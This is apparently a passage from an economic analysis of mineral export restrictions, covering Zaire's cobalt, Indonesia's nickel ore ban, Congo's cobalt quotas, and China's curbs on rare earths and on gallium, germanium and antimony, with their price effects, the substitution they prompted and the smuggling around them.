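A new American mine was a much worse prospect. The Blackbird deposit in Idaho could have met 10–15% of US needs, but only if the price stayed above $25 a pound. The official price had reached that level too briefly to pay for a mine. At the 1983 price of about $5, a mine would have needed a government subsidy of around $20 a pound, or $30 million a year.

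Kessel argues in *Strategic Minerals* (US National Defense University, 1990) that depending on imports does not by itself make a country vulnerable, and that the more pessimistic studies wrongly assumed some minerals would become impossible to get. The events of 1978 partly support that view, since American industry got through the shock and the price effect was gone within five years. But Zaire wanted to sell its cobalt, and a government trying to deny it to the United States would also have stopped the planes carrying it. The episode is good evidence of how users adapt to a high price and a scare, but it cannot show how they would have coped with a deliberate cutoff.

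### Indonesia's nickel-ore bans

Indonesia banned exports of unprocessed nickel ore in January 2014, under a 2009 law that required mining companies to process their ore in the country. The government wanted its customers to build factories there and was not trying to punish them.

Most of the affected buyers were in China, where smelters turned Indonesian ore into nickel pig iron, a cheap alloy of iron and nickel used to make stainless steel. This ore is usually less than 2% nickel. At 1.8%, a smelter needs at least 56 tonnes of dry ore for each tonne of nickel, so even a modest difference in ore prices matters. An export ban lowers the local price because miners who lose their foreign customers have to accept less from local ones. If a smelter in Indonesia pays $20 a tonne less for ore than a smelter in China, it saves more than $1,100 on each tonne of nickel, not including savings on shipping.

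At first the ban looked like an ordinary supply shock. The price of nickel rose by about half in the first few months of 2014, then fell back as Chinese smelters used up stockpiled ore and bought more from the Philippines. Meanwhile, Chinese companies, led by the steelmaker Tsingshan, built smelters in Indonesia, many of them at an industrial park in Morowali, on Sulawesi. The Indonesian government loosened the ban in 2017, letting companies export some low-grade ore if they were building smelters, and restored it in full in January 2020.

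In 2013 Indonesia mined between a sixth and a third of the world's nickel, depending on the source. Its share fell sharply after the ban, then rose to about 60% by 2024. The European Union won a case against the ban at the World Trade Organization in 2022, but Indonesia appealed to the organization's appeals body, which had no judges, and kept the ban.

The government cites exports as evidence of success. President Joko Widodo often pointed out that annual nickel exports had grown from roughly $1 billion, when the country exported raw ore, to more than $30 billion in 2022. These figures measure sales rather than what Indonesians earned. Foreign companies own much of the smelting industry, and many of them received long tax holidays.

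But the economists Hiau Looi Kee and Enze Xie found that the policy harmed Indonesian firms further downstream. This is compatible with the export figures. A ban on exporting ore makes ore cheap for smelters in Indonesia, but the smelters can still sell their metal abroad at the world price. Indonesian manufacturers that need nickel or stainless steel therefore have no guarantee of a discount. The ban attracted smelters, but that does not mean it made Indonesian industry as a whole better off.

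Indonesia is the strongest counterexample to the idea that export restrictions always lose their effect over time. The Soviet Union lost its American market for manganese because buyers developed mines elsewhere. Nickel buyers also had other mines, but the cheapest way to adapt was to invest in Indonesia, and each new smelter there made the country harder to replace. Cheap Indonesian nickel then drove out competitors, including BHP's nickel business in Western Australia, which suspended production in 2024. The same method might not work for a country with poorer ore or less of it. Indonesia's new processing industry also relies heavily on Chinese companies, so it is unclear how freely the country could use its position against China.

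### Congo's cobalt quotas

The Democratic Republic of Congo mined about three-quarters of the world's cobalt when it halted exports to all buyers in February 2025. It aimed to end a glut and raise the price. In October it replaced the halt with quotas. *Congo Cobalt Export Suspension Starts Nov. 30; AP Cites 75% of Supply* (VoltGrid News, 2026) gives the ceiling as 96,600 tonnes for each of 2026 and 2027, less than half of the roughly 204,000 tonnes that Congo produced in 2024. Producers received 87,000 tonnes of each year's quota, and the government kept 9,600 as a strategic reserve.

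The restriction reduced supply. Congo exported only 1,085 tonnes of cobalt in the second quarter of 2025, the first full quarter of the halt, according to *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market. MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) reports that Congo shipped 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, down from more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024.

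Exporters shipped less than the quotas allowed. Nine months of the annual ceiling came to about 72,000 tonnes, and exporters could also ship some of their unused allowance from 2025. Early in the year, the shortfall was partly due to slow approvals. In June the regulator withdrew unused allowances, and Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026) reported that it would transfer them to a state-controlled entity.

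Mining companies could wait because most of them also sell copper from the same ore. *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper* (Ncube, 2026) describes them turning towards copper. Glencore, one of the largest producers, cut its cobalt output by 52% in the first nine months of 2026 (Jamasmie, 2026, *Glencore cobalt output halves as Congo quotas bite*).

The price of cobalt hydroxide, the half-processed material that Congo mainly exports, more than quadrupled. It peaked in April 2026, about fourteen months after the first halt, then almost halved while the quotas were still in force. The price of refined cobalt also fell, by 24% in September alone, to $42,300 a tonne, according to ПРАЙМ's *Мировые цены на кобальт упали на 24% в сентябре* (2026), a Russian news-agency report that attributes the fall to weaker demand in China.

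Recycling was one reason for the decline. Shanghai Metals Market's *Expectations vs Fundamentals* (2026) found that recycled material rose from about 13% of China's cobalt raw-material production in the first quarter of 2025 to about 34% in the second quarter of 2026. China's monthly output of recycled cobalt salts grew from 2,000–2,500 tonnes of contained cobalt to 4,000–4,500 over the year to June 2026. The firm says this effectively filled the gap in imported material.

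That seems to overstate recycling's role. An extra 2,000 tonnes a month is 24,000 tonnes a year, a little over a fifth of the gap of about 107,000 tonnes between Congo's 2024 output and the quota ceiling. Some of the gap didn't need filling because the market had been oversupplied in 2024, and buyers drew down stocks to cover some of the rest. Demand was also weak. Shanghai Metals Market expected a 22% fall in output of lithium cobalt oxide, the battery material used in most phones and laptops.

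Electric-car makers had already been moving away from cobalt for years. Lithium iron phosphate batteries contain neither cobalt nor nickel, and by 2024 they made up almost half of the electric-car battery market by capacity. They store less energy for their weight, but they are cheaper and good enough for many cars, much as ferrites were for radios. Makers of nickel-based batteries also learned to use less cobalt. In one common family of cathodes (the positive side of a battery), cobalt's share of the nickel, manganese and cobalt mix fell from a third to a tenth. Magnet makers have found similar ways to use less of the scarce rare earths.

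This shift began well before February 2025, so Congo's restrictions did not cause it, but they gave battery makers another reason to continue. By the time Congo restricted supply, many of its customers had already tested an alternative and built factories to produce it. Zaire's jet-engine customers were in a much weaker position in 1978.

With shipments at about 42% of their 2024 level, the price has to be about 2.4 times the old one for Congo to earn the same revenue. At the April peak, the price was more than four times its level before the first halt, so Congo was earning more from less cobalt. The price then almost halved, to a little more than twice the pre-halt level, which is close to the point where the policy no longer raises revenue. This calculation is rough because contract prices vary and unsold cobalt may still be worth something later.

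On 30 November 2026 Congo stopped all cobalt exports again. ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026) reports that the regulator blamed falling prices on lower consumption and rising inventories, and wanted to adjust the export limits to demand. The suspension also applies to companies with unused quotas. It has no end date, but the regulator plans to review it after four months.

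As in 1978, the expectation of a shortage was enough to raise the price before the ban took effect. The Northern Miner's *Cobalt price jumps 33% ahead of Congo export ban* (2026) describes the rise in the week of the announcement, when ships were still leaving. Cargoes usually take about two months to reach China through the South African port of Durban, so deliveries to Chinese refiners are unlikely to stop before late January or February 2027.

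The refiners were already struggling before this. Shanghai Metals Market found that by June 2026 most Chinese processing routes were losing money, because Congolese hydroxide had stayed expensive while weak demand pulled down the price of finished products. Congo can hurt these companies, but so far it has not drawn cobalt refining to its own territory as Indonesia did with nickel.

A long halt would also help Indonesia, which is now the world's second-largest cobalt producer because some of its newer nickel plants recover cobalt from the same ore. Congo's power over the cobalt market therefore looks less durable than Indonesia's over nickel. Congo has kept the cobalt price well above its early 2025 level for most of two years, but it had to stop exports a second time to defend that price, and each month without exports benefits recyclers and Indonesia.

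## China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010 to 2015

China produced 97% of the world's rare earths in 2010, according to the Strauss Center's *In CFR Report, Gholz Examines Case of China, Rare Earth Elements* (2014), a summary of a report by the political scientist Eugene Gholz. That is a larger share than Congo has of cobalt production today. Rare earths are seventeen metals used in magnets, catalysts, lamps and coatings, usually in small amounts. In 2010 China cut the amount that foreigners could buy, and prices soared. Most prices had fallen back within three years, but China still dominated the industry when it lifted the quotas in 2015.

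### The embargo on Japan and the quotas on all buyers

Accounts of 2010 often confuse two restrictions. The first was China's export quotas, which applied to every foreign buyer. The government had tightened them gradually for years, then in July 2010 cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72%. According to *Rare Earths and China* (Seaman, 2019), this left 30,000 tonnes for the whole year, when buyers outside China wanted about 55,000. China also charged export taxes of 10–25%. Officials said they wanted to stop illegal mining and pollution.

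The alleged embargo affected only Japan, which bought more than half of China's rare-earth exports. On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu Islands. Japan detained the captain, Zhan Qixiong. About two weeks later, news agencies reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan.

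Chinese officials denied that there was an embargo, and scholars still disagree about whether there was one. The main evidence for an embargo is a survey that Japan's trade ministry ran in October. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018) describes the results. Of the 66 firms that replied, 31 traded in rare earths, and all 31 reported difficulties. A quarter faced new paperwork that they couldn't complete, 35% had licences refused at Chinese customs, and 45% had goods stopped in the customs area. But the political scientist Iain Johnston found no consistent drop in rare-earth arrivals at Japanese ports. Another sceptic, Linus Hagström, pointed out that Japan already had serious complaints about China's rare-earth policy before the collision.

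Vekasi replies that smuggled metal could have filled the gap in the import figures. Gholz and Hughes (2021) similarly argue in *Market structure and economic sanctions* that Japan needed so little that one small ship, carrying a partly smuggled cargo, could cover a large share of normal demand. Chinese customs offices also seem to have acted differently from port to port, which would make the pattern Johnston was looking for harder to detect. The survey may overstate the disruption, because firms with problems were probably more likely to reply. Even so, some obstruction almost certainly took place, though it is harder to say whether Beijing ordered it.

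It is also unclear when the embargo ended. Seaman says it lasted from September to November, whereas Gholz and Hughes say China ended it when the captain came home. Japan released him without charge within days of the first reports of the embargo, and critics accused Prime Minister Naoto Kan of giving in. The trade ministry's October survey fits Seaman's dates better. If shipments were still held up weeks after the captain's release, China had aims beyond getting him back.

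China's political gain was small in either case. The captain's release can't be attributed to the rare-earth restrictions alone, because Beijing had also suspended high-level contacts and detained four Japanese citizens. Japan did not change its position on the islands, and in 2012 its government bought three of them from a private owner, which set off a larger dispute.

### How far prices rose

*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price increases of 2010 and 2011 ranged from tenfold for europium and terbium to 45-fold for cerium. Seaman reports yearly averages, which rose less. The table gives some of these averages in dollars per kilogram of oxide.

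| Metal | Typical use | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | Glass polishing, catalysts | 30 | 100 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Lanthanum | Oil-refining catalysts | 38 | 100 | 58 | 20 | 3 |
| Neodymium | Magnets | 63 | 270 | 124 | 72 | 47 |
| Dysprosium | Heat-resistant magnets | 310 | 1,600 | 1,203 | 557 | 271 |

Averaging hides the peak, which explains part of the difference. Seaman's source also lists identical prices for 2009 and 2010 for all eight metals it covers, so the prices for at least one of those years are probably wrong, and the true rise may have been steeper. The timing of the fall is clearer. Cerium was cheaper in 2012 than in 2010, and neodymium was almost back to its 2010 price by 2013. Dysprosium, one of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths, took until 2015. China kept its quotas at roughly the 2010 level through 2014, so most of the price effect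 disappeared while the quotas were still in force.

The quotas alone don't explain the price peak. By Vekasi's figures, importers came closest to the quota limit in 2010, but prices peaked in 2011. Speculators had moved in, and frightened manufacturers were building stocks of up to two years' supply. Buyers who feared a shortage made it worse, as they had with cobalt in 1978. Santoku, a Japanese rare-earth company, held a year's worth of magnet scrap that it could have recycled at the new prices, but its customers asked it to double the reserve instead.

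### Why the shortage eased

Gholz's *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* gives three reasons why China's pressure faded: investors had already started work on new mines, the Chinese government had poor control over its exporters, and users found ways to get by with less.

The mines were under way because demand had been growing and China had been tightening its quotas since the mid-2000s. Malaysia approved a refinery for the Australian company Lynas in 2007, and the American company Molycorp was preparing to reopen Mountain Pass, a California mine closed since 2002. This head start saved years, but Molycorp restarted production only in 2012 and Lynas's refinery only in 2013, after prices had already fallen a long way. New ore therefore can't have caused the first part of the fall, though the prospect of it may have calmed buyers.

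Leakage could weaken the restrictions quickly. Gholz estimates that smugglers moved 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a year in the late 2000s. The upper figure equals the entire legal export quota for 2010. Exporters could also avoid the quotas legally, because the quotas did not at first cover some alloys. They could mix rare earths with iron and sell the alloy to a buyer, who would separate the metals again. Japanese businesses told Seaman that exporters did the same with steel, and that Chinese material also reached them through Vietnam. China extended the quotas to iron alloys in May 2011, ten months after the large quota cut of July 2010.

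Smugglers had a strong incentive, because rare earths cost foreign buyers about three times as much as buyers inside China between 2010 and 2012, as Alfaro and colleagues estimate from price data. Many small, illegal mines were ready to supply them. Chinese authorities reported seizing 769 tonnes of smuggled products in 2011, less than 4% of the amount smuggled in a typical year before the crisis, even by Gholz's lower estimate.

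Users also found they had been wasteful when rare earths were cheap. Oil refineries use lanthanum in the catalysts that break heavy oil into petrol, and they could use less of it with a small loss of efficiency. Some manufacturers had been buying rare-earth magnets for products that didn't need such strong ones. Others still needed rare-earth magnets but switched to versions with less of the expensive metals. Hitachi Metals, for example, developed motor magnets that needed less dysprosium, which helps magnets keep their strength when hot.

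Seaman cites an estimate that shortage fears and technological change cut yearly demand for rare earths by about 50,000 tonnes, or nearly a third, between 2011 and 2016. The quotas were only partly responsible. LED lamps were already replacing fluorescent ones, which use europium, terbium and yttrium, and lithium-ion batteries were replacing an older type that contained lanthanum. High prices sped up both changes.

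Electric-car motors were a harder problem, much as jet engines had been for cobalt. The motors run hot, so their magnets need dysprosium, and a motor with ordinary ferrite magnets would be about 30% heavier. Tesla and Renault sold cars whose motors used no permanent magnets, but most carmakers kept using rare earths. In 2019 Seaman reported that nearly all the world's dysprosium still came from China.

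### Whether the embargo changed Japan's behaviour

Gholz and Hughes use the episode to test their theory that the damage from sanctions depends on how few sellers there are, how large a share of the market the target buys, and how easily its firms can use less of the product. The target's share matters because traders can redirect supplies to a small buyer, as oil traders did during the Arab embargo of 1973, but have more trouble replacing everything a dominant buyer needs. China was nearly the only seller of rare earths and Japan the largest foreign buyer, so conditions for sanctions should have been very favourable. They found that Japan adjusted anyway, and concluded that sanctions can do less damage than simple measures of dependence suggest.

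The embargo was too short to support such a broad conclusion. It lasted two months at most, and Japanese firms had some rare earths in stock. Gholz and Hughes acknowledge that China may never have been fully committed to it. The quotas lasted much longer and are better evidence on durability, although they always left foreign buyers a legal supply.

Japan acted as if the threat was serious. On 1 October 2010 its trade ministry invited companies to apply for subsidies to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths, and it eventually offered about 42 billion yen ($513 million). Of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 aimed to use less or find substitutes, 62 were for recycling, and only seven were for new sources of supply. China's actions had also given several of its neighbours a reason to work more closely with Japan, whose foreign ministry sought rare-earth agreements with Kazakhstan,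 Mongolia, India, Vietnam and others.

Vekasi tested statistically whether the embargo or the quotas drove this change. The outcome was how diversified each country's rare-earth imports were, measured with an inverted Herfindahl-Hirschman index where 0 means a single supplier and values near 1 mean many. The index rose from around 0.2 for both Japan and the United States before 2010 to about 0.6 for Japan and 0.4 for the United States by 2014.

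The test used monthly data from 2005 to 2014 and a vector error correction model, which suits variables that drift over time but stay linked, such as prices in neighbouring markets. The model estimates how a variable responds to recent changes and to any gap between it and the others. Vekasi included the diversification index, the price of Chinese rare earths relative to world prices, the distance between exports and the quota, and a variable set to 0 until the embargo and 1 afterwards.

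The embargo variable raised Japan's index by 0.144, more than four times the standard error of 0.031. For the United States the effect was 0.013, well within the margin of error. After Vekasi accounted for the embargo, prices and quotas had no clear effect in either country. Vekasi concludes that Chinese coercion, rather than scarcity, drove Japan to diversify.

The comparison with the United States is the test's most persuasive part, since American buyers faced the same quotas without the embargo. But Japan imported far more rare earths, so the quotas threatened it more too. The test's embargo variable switches on in September 2010 and stays on, so it also captures anything else that changed in Japan afterwards, including the subsidies. The index overstates Japan's diversification because it counts imports from Vietnam, much of which, Vekasi notes, came from Chinese mines. The embargo probably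 sped up Japan's search for other suppliers, but the test can't show by how much.

### How scarcity directed invention

Japan's subsidies favoured using less over digging more, and private inventors elsewhere made the same choice. The reason has to do with how hard rare earths are to replace. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is the percentage by which users shift from one input to another when its relative price rises by 1%. If existing technology stays the same, spending on the input, relative to spending on the others, changes as follows:

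change in relative spending = (change in relative price)^(1 − ε)

If the price of an input quadruples and ε is 2, users switch to alternatives so readily that their relative spending on the input falls to a quarter of its earlier level. If ε is 0.5, they have few alternatives, so they buy half as much at four times the price, and their relative spending doubles.

An inventor who finds a way to use less of an input can earn more when firms spend more on that input. A price rise increases this spending when the elasticity is below 1, which makes such inventions more profitable, but above 1 customers leave and the market for them shrinks. Economists call this directed technological change. The inputs that look most dangerous to depend on may therefore attract the most inventive effort after a cutoff.

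Alfaro and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to sort about 30,000 patents connected with rare earths by industry and to pick out those that made better use of rare earths or replaced them. One of those picked out came from Daesung Electric, a South Korean company that had redesigned a position sensor to work without rare-earth magnets. The company mentioned the recent rise in rare-earth prices in its application. The sorting was fairly loose, however, and the selected patents also included one on golf-ball rubber made with a neodymium catalyst.

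They then measured how exposed each industry was to the restrictions. For every dollar of an industry's final sales, they calculated how much of each rare earth went into the product, including the amount in parts bought from other industries. They weighted each metal by how poor its substitutes were, using expert ratings of the technology available in 2008. An industry that relied on dysprosium therefore counted as more exposed than one that spent the same amount on an easily replaced metal.

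The estimate comes from a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change after 2010 in highly exposed industries with the change in less exposed industries in the same country. Anything that affected all of a country's industries equally, such as a recession, cancels out. The method assumes that patents and exports in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the restrictions, as they roughly did before 2010.

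Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more of these patents after the restrictions began. Exposed industries inside China, which still had cheap rare earths, showed no clear increase. Exports followed the same pattern. For each standard deviation of exposure, yearly export growth outside China was 0.35 percentage points higher, which adds up to about 3% by 2018. The gain came mainly from larger quantities rather than higher prices.

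The export result is surprising, since the restrictions raised these industries' costs. But it shows only that exposed industries did better than other industries in the same country, which could be true even if the restrictions hurt both overall. The effect was clearest in Japan, weaker in Europe, and indistinguishable from zero in the United States.

Growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines is an obvious rival explanation, because both use rare-earth magnets and both industries grew after 2010. Alfaro and colleagues adjusted for each industry's total patenting and for growth in its export markets. They also note that the surge in rare-earth patents ended after China dropped the quotas in 2015, although the green industries kept growing. This addresses the rival explanation well for patents but less completely for exports, for which the study period runs to 2018. Their adjustment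 for subsidies uses data from before the crisis, so it misses the programme Japan started in October 2010. Some of the invention they attribute to high prices may therefore have resulted from public funding.

### What invention was worth

Alfaro and colleagues also built a model of the world economy to estimate how much this invention saved. The model covers 14 industries in five regions, with China as the only source of rare earths, and treats the restrictions as an export tax that triples the price for foreigners. They ran it twice, once with technology fixed and once with firms free to redirect their research. The table gives the change in each region's total consumption.

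| Region | Technology fixed | Firms can innovate |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |
| Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
| United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |
| China | +0.120% | +0.030% |

Innovation removes about three-quarters of both the loss abroad and China's gain. The model's estimates of ε explain which industries respond most. Research shifts strongly toward saving rare earths in transport equipment, where ε is 0.77, and away from saving them in textiles, where it is 1.39.

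A further run of the model suggests why China restricted exports and not just mining. If China produces 20% less rare earths and charges everyone the same price, its own manufacturers also pay more, the whole world invents ways to use less, and China loses along with its customers. An export restriction instead gives Chinese factories a cost advantage, at least until foreign inventors find ways to offset it.

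These are long-run results, and the model does not estimate how many years the adjustment takes. The European Central Bank (ECB) estimated that a strict but partial Chinese restriction lasting 18 months would reduce US output by 0.3–0.6%, and by around 2% in the most extreme cases. Eighteen months is long enough to exhaust Western stocks but too short for lasting substitution. Even the lower figure is several times any loss in the Alfaro model. One reason is that the ECB allowed for physical shortages, whereas firms in the Alfaro model can always buy more if they pay the higher price. The two estimates are compatible if a restriction does most of its damage in the first year or two, in which case a government that wants a concession would have to win it quickly.

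### Why China stayed dominant

In March 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's rare-earth export quotas at the World Trade Organization. China said the quotas conserved a limited resource, but the judges decided that they served industrial policy and ruled against China in 2014. China ended the quotas in 2015 and replaced them with export licences and a tax on mining. The complaint restored foreign buyers' access to Chinese rare earths, which removed the last protection for the new mines outside China.

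Most of those mines were already in financial trouble. High prices had financed more than 200 projects, and known deposits outside China grew from 16.5 million to 87.3 million tonnes between 2010 and 2015. But the cuts in rare-earth use that ended the shortage also shrank the market for new mines. The stock-market value of rare-earth companies outside China fell from $19 billion in spring 2011 to $1 billion in 2015.

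Molycorp was the largest casualty. About half of the rare-earth content at its Mountain Pass mine is cerium and a third is lanthanum, the two metals in the earlier table that lost the most value. About 12% is neodymium and 4% is praseodymium, both used in magnets. At the average prices Seaman reports, a kilogram of that mixture was worth about $125 in 2011, $50 when the mine restarted in 2012, and $10 in 2015. Molycorp went bankrupt that year and the mine stopped producing.

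Lynas faced the same prices and survived. Its ore contains more of the magnet metals, and its lenders were patient. JOGMEC, Japan's state resources agency, and the trading company Sojitz agreed in 2011 to provide $250 million, and they eased the terms when Lynas could not repay on time. An ordinary bank would have had less reason to wait, since Japan also wanted the metal. In 2023 JOGMEC and Sojitz put in another A$200 million in return for first claim on much of the dysprosium and terbium from Lynas's mine. Lynas was still the largest rare-earth refiner outside China in 2024.

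Japan's dependence on China fell as a result. China supplied more than 90% of Japan's rare-earth imports by weight before 2010 and around 60% in early 2018, though the material that came through Vietnam makes the drop look larger than it was. US efforts achieved less. Mountain Pass reopened in 2018 under a new company, MP Materials, with a Chinese firm as a minority shareholder. *China's Global Monopoly on Rare-Earth Elements* (Ferreira and Critelli, 2022) reports that the United States mined 12% of the world's rare earths in 2019 but sent the ore to China for refining. China's share of world mining fell to about 60–70%, while its share of refining stayed near 90%.

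Ferreira and Critelli blame the failure of Western producers on limit pricing, in which a dominant seller keeps its price too low for newcomers to make a profit. Suppose the dominant seller can produce a metal for $30 a kilogram, and a newcomer needs $60 to cover its running costs and pay for its plant. With no rivals, the dominant seller could charge $100 and earn $70 a kilogram. If newcomers arrive after two years and push the price down to $45, it earns $15 a kilogram from then on. Over ten years it makes 2 × $70 + 8 × $15 = $260 for each kilogram it sells per year. If it charges $59 from the start, newcomers stay out and it makes 10 × $29 = $290.

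Low prices also make recycling unprofitable and give buyers less reason to keep stockpiles. The dominant seller may not need to keep its price low always, since the threat of a price cut already deters lenders. Lenders also struggle to judge how low the price could go, because outsiders know little about Chinese producers' costs. Some American officials and executives use similar reasoning when they argue for selling China weaker AI chips to keep it dependent.

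The events of 2010 to 2015 are weak evidence that China practised limit pricing, which means deliberately keeping prices low to deter competitors. Its export quotas first pushed prices up, which attracted new producers. Prices then fell mainly because buyers stopped hoarding and used less. Ferreira and Critelli cite the bankruptcies of Molycorp and Lynas, but Lynas never went bankrupt. They also predicted that China could no longer hold prices down for long, because its own factories needed more rare earths than it mined. But China raised its yearly mining quota from 168,000 tonnes in 2021 to 270,000 in 2024, and the price of neodymium fell by more than half from its 2022 peak. Investors in new mines have to plan for such a fall whether or not China intends it.

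China also dealt with smuggling by consolidating the industry. It set out to merge more than 2,000 mines into six state-owned groups, and by 2024 only two groups received mining quotas. The government wanted the mergers partly to reduce pollution and illegal mining, but they also removed many of the small producers who had supplied smugglers. When China introduced new export licences in 2025, it had far fewer companies to police than in 2010.

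## China's curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony since 2023

China tried out its new export licences on much smaller markets before applying them to rare earths. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in September 2024, then banned sales of all three to the United States in December 2024. American imports of gallium metal and antimony oxide rose in 2025, partly because Chinese material arrived through other countries. But buyers paid much more, and by late 2026 mines and refineries outside China still produced very little gallium.

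### Two by-products and a mined metal

Gallium arsenide and gallium nitride chips work at higher frequencies or power levels than silicon chips, which makes them useful in radar and telecommunications. The same compounds emit light in LEDs and lasers. Integrated circuits account for 73% of American gallium consumption, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary. Germanium goes into optical fibres, infrared lenses and the solar cells of satellites, according to the agency's *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). Antimony is cheaper, and industry uses far more of it, mainly in flame retardants, lead-acid batteries and ammunition.

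Nearly all gallium is a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 grams of gallium a tonne. At the average US import price in 2025, $580 a kilogram, the gallium in a tonne of bauxite would be worth $29 if all of it could be recovered. Refineries process bauxite to make alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and a high gallium price gives them little reason to process more. They can install equipment to extract gallium from ore they already handle, but the investment pays only if the price stays high for years. Ore is plentiful, since all the gallium that the United States reports using in a year is contained in about 380,000 tonnes of bauxite, a fraction of what one large refinery handles.

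Germanium comes mostly from zinc ores and some coal, so its supply also responds less directly to its own price. A Tennessee mine that produced zinc concentrate containing germanium suspended work in November 2023. It was still shut at the end of 2025, although the price of germanium had roughly tripled. Companies mine antimony for its own value as well as recovering it alongside gold, so its supply can respond more directly to price.

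China makes almost all the world's raw gallium. Estimates of its share of germanium range from about 60% to 92%, because most producers don't publish their output. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a Swedish study based on Chinese customs records, puts China's share of antimony at 48% of mining and 63% of refining.

### From licences to a suspended ban

China announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, nine months after the first US chip controls and a few months after the Netherlands and Japan had joined them. The rules officially applied to every country equally, but Wachtmeister found that exports of both metals to the United States and the Netherlands stopped as soon as the rules took effect on 1 August. The Netherlands had been the main destination for China's raw gallium. Exports to Japan and Germany resumed within months.

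On 2 December 2024 the US government announced more controls on chipmaking equipment. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and promised stricter checks on graphite. The order also banned resale to the United States through third countries and sales of any dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users.

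A trader quoted in Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls* said of the ban that Beijing had "just officialized something that they were already doing". Gallium in Rotterdam cost $470–550 a kilogram three days after the announcement, the same as a month earlier, although some sellers withdrew their offers while they waited to see how China would enforce the ban. *What will be the impact of gallium and germanium export bans*, from the minerals consultancy Project Blue, also called the ban symbolic. The ban on resale mattered more because it gave Chinese officials a legal basis for pursuing shipments that had already left the country.

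China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, after the Busan truce. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said the extension roughly matched the timing of the truce. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on sales to American military users remained in force.

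The suspension of the ban did not restore normal trade, because exporters still needed licences. More than a year later, AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (8 December 2026) reported that China had approved less than one tonne, at most about 5% of annual American consumption.

### Prices inside and outside China

In Europe, the price of gallium rose by 365% between the months before the controls and its peak in 2025. The price of germanium rose by 400% and that of antimony by 437%. Wachtmeister found much smaller increases for gallium inside China, where the price fell for part of the period. This price gap helps Chinese manufacturers in the same way the rare-earth quotas did after 2010.

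The price gap was still large in 2026. Trading Economics (2026) gives a Chinese gallium price of 1,975 yuan a kilogram in March, or about $275. In May, European buyers were paying around $2,350 for high-purity gallium, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Ex-China High-Purity Gallium Prices Continued to Rise Sharply* (2026). The Chinese price is probably for less pure metal, so comparing the two does not fairly measure the effect of the controls. But 观察者网's *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, put gallium and germanium prices outside China at nine to ten times their 2023 levels by September.

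Antimony eventually became cheaper, while gallium and germanium kept getting more expensive. According to S&P Global's *Antimony Market Report* (2026), the European price rose from about $23 a kilogram in August 2024 to $63 in mid-2025, then fell to about $27 after the suspension. The suspension can't fully explain the fall, because it covered all three metals and antimony had already been falling for months before November 2025. Pitts (2026) attributes the fall to users who had bought too much in the panic and were running down their stocks, as cobalt users did after 1978. Antimony also has ready substitutes in many flame retardants, while demand for gallium and germanium was growing with AI and fibre-optic networks.

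### What American buyers paid and received

The table combines figures from Schnebele, Tolcin and Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*, the USGS summary for that metal. The 2025 quantities are estimates.

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports (kg) | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports (kg) | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
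| Reported gallium consumption (kg) | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| Gallium import price ($/kg) | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| Germanium metal imports (kg) | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| Germanium dioxide imports (kg of germanium) | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Germanium metal price, Europe ($/kg) | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |
| Antimony oxide imports (tonnes) | 17,000 | 14,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 |
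| Antimony price ($/lb) | 6.18 | 5.49 | 10.24 | 25 |

Antimony was the cheapest of the three metals by weight but probably cost the United States the most. Klochko estimates that the country consumed 45,000 tonnes in 2025. That amount was worth about $2.5 billion at the year's average price and would have cost about $540 million at the 2023 price. The actual increase in spending was smaller if some buyers had long-term contracts. The United States spent only about $15 million on gallium metal in 2025, and most of the increase in gallium spending came from buying more of the metal.

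### Resale through third countries

The evidence that buyers bypassed China's export ban is clearest for antimony. *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by BNN Bloomberg, found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in nearly the previous three years combined. Each country has a single antimony smelter, and Mexico's reopened only in April. Both countries had also become top-three markets for Chinese antimony, though neither was in the top ten in 2023.

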